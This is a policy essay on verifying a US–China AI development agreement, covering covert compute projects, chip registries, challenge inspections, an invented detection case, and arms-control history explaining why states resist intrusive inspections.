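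They think someone would very likely detect a project of this size even without new technology, but they are less sure of this than of their main conclusion. They would be very confident by 2040 that no covert project existed, because they expect better lie detectors and ways to monitor AI without exposing secrets. The lie detectors are a weak part of the argument, given the doubts about today's polygraphs.

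The estimates also depend on when the deal begins. The authors think the prospects look very good if it starts a year before AI can fully automate programming, and would be better still if it started much earlier. They would worry much more about covert projects if AI were already speeding up its own development, because a secret team could then take more capable systems with it. They remain uncertain about their analysis of covert projects and have asked other researchers to improve it.

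### What critics of Plan A dispute

Searching for existing chips requires a reliable starting total. Nvidia's records show who bought a chip, but would be least reliable where buyers had lied. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The gap between those figures is more than twice the size of the hidden project in the scenario. Many of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, and China could declare them when it joined, but the United States would have no reliable total to compare with the declaration.

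One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would publish a method so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centres useless. He wanted governments to restrict the publication of new methods, and China and the United States to station officials permanently in each other's laboratories.

Another reader objected to that remedy because, if officials from both countries knew about the efficient method, each government could use it without the other finding out. One of Plan A's authors replied that he was open to stricter controls if governments had the will to impose them, but that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

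The plan already tries to slow the development of new algorithms. It would let progress come mainly from adding chips at monitored sites, on the reasoning that ideas leak to covert projects but chips do not. The plan acknowledges that this leaves another weakness, which the researcher Tom Davidson has described as "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed, both countries would have an enormous stock of chips that they could quickly use for unrestricted research. A version that limited the number of chips would reduce that danger and, according to the plan, might also be easier to enforce.

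A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would gain from signing the deal and cheating, even if its secret project achieved little, because the deal would slow the United States. The reader therefore thought the chance of this was much higher than 10%. The blog's case that a covert project would be slow is only a partial answer to this objection. China probably would not win a race from a hidden data centre, but slowing a rival could be worthwhile in itself. However, the deal would also slow China's own companies, which would face the same limits.

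*What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the plan the best blueprint anyone has published but argues that its weakest link is conduct rather than technology. Even if inspectors found clear evidence, leaders could explain it away. The essay therefore proposes a standard of behaviour for the people who make the decisions, though this would be hard to enforce against a head of government. Still, the risk that leaders will explain away evidence applies to every system described here. The "dry tinder" problem makes it more serious for Plan A, because leaders who feared a sudden race would have a strong reason to accept a doubtful excuse.

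### Challenge inspections

If questions do not resolve a suspicion, inspectors need access to the site. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, which one state can demand at a site that another has not declared. These are modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state. The inspected state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever requested such an inspection.

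Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a request for a challenge inspection goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections. Its executive council can block the request within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider it frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. After the team arrives, the state can take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors into the site, and it may cover equipment or restrict access to particular rooms to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

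A wait of four and a half days may be acceptable for a chemical plant, because traces of a nerve agent can remain on pipes and walls after a hurried clean-up. Data centre operators, however, could erase their records within minutes. The convention lets inspectors check goods vehicles leaving the site during the wait, which would make removing racks of servers risky. But it does not let them search departing staff, any of whom could carry a copy of a model in a pocket.

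An AI agreement would therefore need to give inspectors much faster access, or at least the right to cut the site's outside connections and seal its computers on arrival. A state would find either harder to accept in a building where it also did legitimate secret work.

The right to request an inspection may have discouraged some violations, even though nobody has used it. But because it is untested, nobody knows whether a determined government would let the inspectors in. States have reason to hesitate before making a request, because they have to reveal which building they suspect and the accused state may respond with a request of its own. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state will look more trustworthy than before, even if it moved the evidence in time.

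### One omission, from mismatch to decision

The following case is invented. It assumes an agreement with the MIRI draft's limits, a chip registry and a right to challenge inspections.

A member state declares 1,000 H100s at a university computing centre. The registry shows that the centre received 3,000 four years earlier, and the state says it scrapped the other 2,000. At a normal failure rate of 3% a year, only about 340 would have broken in that time.

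Analysts in the verifying state look for another explanation. Satellite images show that a weather institute in the same province has installed new cooling units, suitable for a load of about 1 MW. The institute's staff list includes five engineers who used to work at the computing centre. Both findings could have innocent explanations, and the cooling units look like those of a hospital.

The analysts began with a 5% chance that the state had hidden the chips. They judge that the scrapping figure is five times as likely if it did, the cooling units twice as likely, and the engineers' move three times as likely. If the clues are independent, the chance rises to 61%. But perhaps the university shut down most of its computing centre, which would explain both the scrapped chips and the engineers' new jobs. Leaving out the engineers' move reduces the chance to 34%, which is enough to justify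 questioning the state but not accusing it.

The inspected state has 30 days to answer. It produces serial numbers and a recycling company's records for 1,200 of the chips. It says a dealer bought the other 800 for parts, but the dealer has closed and left no records. The verifying state requests a challenge inspection of the weather institute.

Inspectors enter the site four days after arriving in the country. They find 640 H100s running a weather forecast. The storage drives are new, and the activity records begin that week.

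The inspectors can now prove one violation, whatever the chips were doing, because the state has kept 640 of them together outside a monitored site and the limit is 16. They cannot prove that anyone used the chips for a banned training run. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could have completed one such run in 45 days, or about 16 runs in two years. Interviews with the five engineers might help, if they dare to talk.

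The inspectors report these facts. Harack and colleagues define verification as a way for states to assess one another's compliance, which leaves governments to decide how to respond. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement carried out through the monitoring equipment, such as switching off chips, so that no single state can abuse it. They also suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The inspected state's refusal to say where the other 160 chips are could then count as a violation.

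Under the MIRI draft, members could respond with sanctions or visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt the forbidden development. The United States and China would each have a seat on the executive council. If either were accused, its representative could describe the 640 chips as a record-keeping mistake at a weather institute, and other members might accept this to save the agreement.

The simplest decision is to move those chips to a monitored site, which even the accused state might support. The missing 160 are more urgent. They could complete a banned training run in about six months, so a council that negotiated for longer than that might be too late to prevent one.

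## Would states accept the disclosure such systems require?

Chip registries, staff lists and challenge inspections work only if governments first agree to show a rival their equipment, people and buildings. Governments have rarely agreed to this for weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is the risk that access proving a state's compliance could also expose its weaknesses.

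### Why governments refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for arms races, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete. A state could in principle let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and its rival would then not need to trust it. They conclude that the inspections themselves must have a drawback.

In one model of arms control, a state monitors another that might secretly arm. Monitoring has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

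The amount of monitoring needed depends on what cheating could gain. In simplified form, leaving out the lower value of future gains, the condition for deterrence is:

(*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*) × *L* ≥ *s* × *G* − *c*

Suppose a government that arms in secret has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given period. In invented units, success is worth 150, the attempt costs 2, and the government loses 20 if the deal ends. To deter cheating, monitors would have to detect 61% of attempts that have not yet succeeded. If success were worth only 100, 33% would be enough. A government that expects a decisive advantage from advanced AI therefore needs closer watching than one that expects a modest advantage.

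The model also assumes that everyone finds out immediately when secret arming succeeds. That assumption fits a new missile better than a secret AI model, which its owner could use for months without anyone noticing.

Governments have found it easier to limit weapons they could watch from outside. They agreed to limit warships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections, but talks on armies and aircraft failed in the same period, partly because Britain would not accept the inspections such limits required. Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict between the need for inspections and reluctance to accept them in the Cold War and in Iraq. The arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, although this does not show how much of that spending the conflict caused.

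### When civil and military uses look alike

The severity of the conflict depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military uses from civil ones, and by how widely armed forces and the civil economy use them. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and each visit reveals more about a state's other activities when the technology is widely used. The paper calls the combination of both problems a "dead zone" for arms control.

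Nuclear technology has only one of these problems. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. But they learn little there about a country's aircraft or tanks, which helps explain why so many governments let them in.

In the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and companies had come to rely on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of American-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the disclosures involved in closer monitoring could create an unacceptable risk.

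Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well, and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. Their data cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, so the data don't test this forecast. The forecast is strongest for rules that single out military AI. If a rule covers every training run above a certain size, inspectors don't have to distinguish a military run from a commercial one.

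Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, a ban on all motor vehicles, civil and military. It might have needed no inspections, but the civil economy would have lost the use of the vehicles. A duty to declare large training runs would sacrifice far less than a ban, but it would still expose secrets because the same data centres do so many kinds of work.

### What a rival would learn

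A staff list can expose other secrets when the people on it do several jobs. Iraq's Special Security Office both concealed weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed to interview its staff to confirm that the programmes had ended, but what they learned could also have helped someone planning a coup. Similarly, engineers on a declared AI project may also break codes for an intelligence agency. A rival could compare staff lists from year to year, see which specialists had moved, and guess at new priorities.

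A data-centre register would give a rival addresses to attack or sabotage. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that it could also show how quickly a state can increase its computing power and where it has bottlenecks.

States can be as reluctant to reveal weakness as strength. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspections might reveal how low some of the country's stocks of war material had fallen, a risk that was acceptable only while other countries didn't know about it. Britain also feared that France would then stop believing its promise of help against Germany. A state with far fewer military AI chips than others assume would have the same reason to keep its register private.

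Inspections reveal the most. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, so inspectors could learn how his guards protected him. The CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In recorded meetings, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether giving inspectors more access would endanger the regime. Fear of a coup explains much of Iraq's obstruction, which American officials took as evidence of hidden weapons.

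An AI data centre might run a commercial chatbot, intelligence analysis and military software on the same machines. An inspector checking one training run could see how the owner connects and secures those machines, and might also see other customers' work.

### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and its lack of inspections supports their theory. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the building around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

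States spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would do little to increase confidence in compliance but would put national security and business secrets at risk.

Besides the technology, Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls as causes. Some developing countries wanted fewer restrictions on trade in biological equipment, and better inspections could not have settled that disagreement.

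Technology alone does not easily explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. Chemical plants are just as much a part of civil industry as biological facilities, and many of them could make weapons. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the chemical inspections partly to the minor role of these weapons in armed forces, which limits the military secrets inspectors could expose. But they describe biological weapons as confined to specialised units too, so politics must explain part of the difference. This fits their view that technology constrains agreements but does not determine them.

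In one respect, states would find disclosure harder to accept for AI than for chemicals. Armed forces are likely to use AI for many purposes, so a visit to a military data centre could reveal much more than a visit to a chemical store.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley examines a deliberately demanding agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computing on covered chips. The agreement would forbid undeclared or unmonitored runs above that threshold, but it would not require either country to limit its AI development.

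National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical body would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and other evidence. If it found a mismatch, the body could request controlled access to a site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

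Daley argues that such an agreement could undermine itself:

1. A government fears that its rival will use the records for spying, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, the other government is less sure that no undeclared run took place.
3. Politicians, security agencies and other opponents at home cite that doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more intrusive access, which increases the original fear of spying.

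Better AI could make disclosure riskier, because software that finds a forbidden training run can also work out other things from the same records. If a site reports every week whether it did a large run, the 52 answers in a year show how often the laboratory starts one. A rival could combine these answers with satellite images, hiring data and publications, and keep them for more capable software to analyse later. The inspected government therefore has to consider what its data might reveal in ten years as well as now.

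This prediction concerns an agreement that does not exist, so nobody can say how strong the effect would be. The Soviet Union raised a related objection early in the Cold War. It regarded checks on military activity without disarmament as equivalent to espionage, as Allan Krass explains in a 1985 study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Daley's agreement would be open to this objection because it offers warning but does not limit the rival's AI.

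### Three inspections or seven

How much doubt about compliance a government can accept is partly a political choice. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, distinguishes monitoring, which gathers information, from verification, a judgement about compliance made at the political level. The dispute over nuclear test inspections in the early 1960s illustrates the difference.

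Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered to allow three visits a year, while the United States proposed 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew the offer, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

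Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted inspections again in December 1962, apparently after a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had spoken to a Soviet deputy minister without an interpreter. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet side seems to have understood that two to four visits would be enough, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. By February 1963, the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union would allow two or three.

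Daley points out that no technical expert had calculated either government's figure. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7% chance. If seismologists could narrow the list to ten tremors, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%. Seismologists could improve the odds, but they could not determine whether 30% was enough, because that depended on how much harm one secret test could do and how much a government feared being caught. President Kennedy's own advisers disagreed about how many visits they needed.

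Khrushchev withdrew the offer on 15 July 1963. Three weeks later the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, the only kind that would have needed inspections, and the United States went on testing underground.

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that people use claims about verification to promote the security outcome they want. Opponents of a full test ban emphasised that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity sends out weaker seismic waves. They were right, but it was much less certain that a state could dig such a cavity and contain the explosion without leaving other evidence, as supporters of a ban stressed.

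Gallagher's account ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a full test ban was not a priority, even if it could be satisfactorily verified. Better instruments alone would not have persuaded that government. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly object that a small cluster might stay hidden, even if better verification would not change their minds, though such a cluster might also be a real danger. Evidence about how many chips the cluster would need, and what they could do, would help show whether the objection is sound.

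American officials have also changed their standard for verification. In the 1970s they asked for "adequate" verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes how the Reagan administration replaced this with "effective" verification, a stricter test that emphasised on-site inspections. The negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as detecting any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. James Baker, a later secretary of state, added that it should detect patterns of smaller violations, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*.

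Neither wording requires certainty. Applied to AI, Nitze's definition would require inspectors to detect a forbidden training run before the developer finished the model and copied it. The definition does not specify how large a run must be to count as militarily significant.

### Ways to reveal less

Negotiators have sometimes reduced the conflict between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify limits on medium-range missiles. American officials later realised they could not accept such visits to their own factories. In the second round of talks they proposed closer monitoring of a single production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

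The Soviet leadership also reconsidered, concluding that the military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which were embarrassing but did not affect the balance of power. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987, although American officials knew that inspectors could miss some violations. Both governments wanted an agreement enough to accept less access and some remaining doubt, so Daley's loop is not inevitable.

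Managed access, which lets the inspected state hide unrelated secrets during a visit, already exists for nuclear and chemical sites. It is less useful in a data centre, where the sensitive material is mostly inside the machines.

Checks that reveal only a yes or no would suit data centres better, but for AI they are still at the research stage. Cryptographers can already prove some statements about a computation without revealing the data behind it. Daley reports that recent work has measured and reduced the information leaked by six narrow verification tasks. Nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could protect secrets from a hostile government.

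Engineers are testing some parts of these systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes its pilot system, which combines network taps with repeated computations on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo sells hardware engineering, so it has an interest in the field's success. Its pilot is also far smaller than a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, and its account gives no error rates.

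The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also provide neutral inspectors. In theory, such a body could see everything and tell the other side only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both states trust the body to report violations and keep out spies. The CIA's reported use of the UN inspection teams in Iraq gives governments good reason to doubt that spies would be kept out.

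Reciprocal rules are common in arms control, but they can affect each side differently. Many American data centres already appear in permits and company announcements, while Chinese military sites do not. If the two countries exchanged equivalent lists, the United States would probably learn more. The Soviet Union faced a similar imbalance during the Cold War, and Coe and Vaynman cite it to explain why Washington favoured inspections and Moscow resisted them.

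Limiting the rules to very large-scale computing, as Baker and colleagues propose, would not protect a government's most secret work if that work ran in the same large data centres. Daley adds that the size of a training run may become a poorer guide to danger, because developers can also improve a model's results by giving it more computing power when it answers questions.

### Whether a leading state gains anything

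A state that is ahead has the strongest reason to refuse. If it expects its lead to become permanent, it can only lose by warning its rival early. Daley accepts this and says the agreement he proposes makes sense only if both states expect development to continue, neither believes a small lead will last, and emergency responses to a surprise would do more harm than secrecy does good.

A small difference in belief can change a state's decision about disclosure. Suppose a leading state values a permanent lead at 1,000 units and thinks secrecy raises its chance of getting one by one percentage point. Secrecy is then worth 10 units. If mutual declarations would save the state 20 units by preventing expensive reactions to false alarms, it should accept them. If secrecy raised the chance by five points, it would be worth 50 units and the state should refuse. Nobody can measure these chances, so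 two advisers with the same intelligence reports could give opposite advice.

Disclosure can also protect the state that discloses. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets. But they recognised that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so give it less reason to attack. An American laboratory might benefit similarly if China would otherwise assume the worst about it.

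A trailing state would welcome warning of its rival's progress, but might not want to reveal how far behind it was. China would also have reason to be cautious because a full chip register could show the United States which restricted chips had reached China, and so help US officials close the smuggling routes. Vaynman and Volpe wrote in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it had caught up. The AI talks that resumed in 2026 have not required either country to disclose its chips.

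In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states with rival aims can still reach a deal if it saves both sides enough money or reduces the danger to them enough, and if they can detect cheating. The American-Soviet agreements support this view. They offer less guidance on AI, because each superpower already had enough nuclear weapons to survive a modest disadvantage, whereas a government might believe that it could never recover from losing an AI race.

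### The countries that host the computers

A treaty between the United States and China could not give their inspectors the right to enter a data centre in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. Daley notes that a real system would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. The 1987 missile treaty is a precedent. The United States had based missiles in four European countries and planned to base them in a fifth, so it signed a separate agreement with all five to let Soviet inspectors visit.

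Those countries were American allies, and the missiles belonged to the United States. A commercial data centre may have owners in one country and customers in several others. The host country might have few secrets of its own in the building, but it could lose business if foreign inspectors saw what the data centre's customers were doing. Listing the site in a register could also make it a military target in a war between other countries.

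If a country that hosts data centers refused inspections, developers could move undeclared training runs there. The United States could then restrict that country's supply of chips, which gives it more influence over host countries than China has. A host might therefore see the inspections as an American demand and ask for an international body instead. Krass's study for SIPRI found that many governments disliked verification by the few states that could afford their own satellites and sensors. An international body could at least share its findings with smaller states, and perhaps hire some of its inspectors from them.

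Smaller states have sometimes wanted looser checks than the great powers did. In 1961 India asked the UN General Assembly to support an inspection-free ban on all nuclear tests, but the Kennedy administration rejected the idea. A government that mainly wants the great powers to slow down may care more about getting an agreement quickly than about catching every violation.

Hosts could also ask for something in return. Vaynman and Volpe cite research showing that states without nuclear weapons won concessions from Washington or Moscow for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which itself promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology. A country with large data centres might similarly admit inspectors in exchange for a guaranteed supply of AI chips, though inspectors would then have more chips to count with each shipment.
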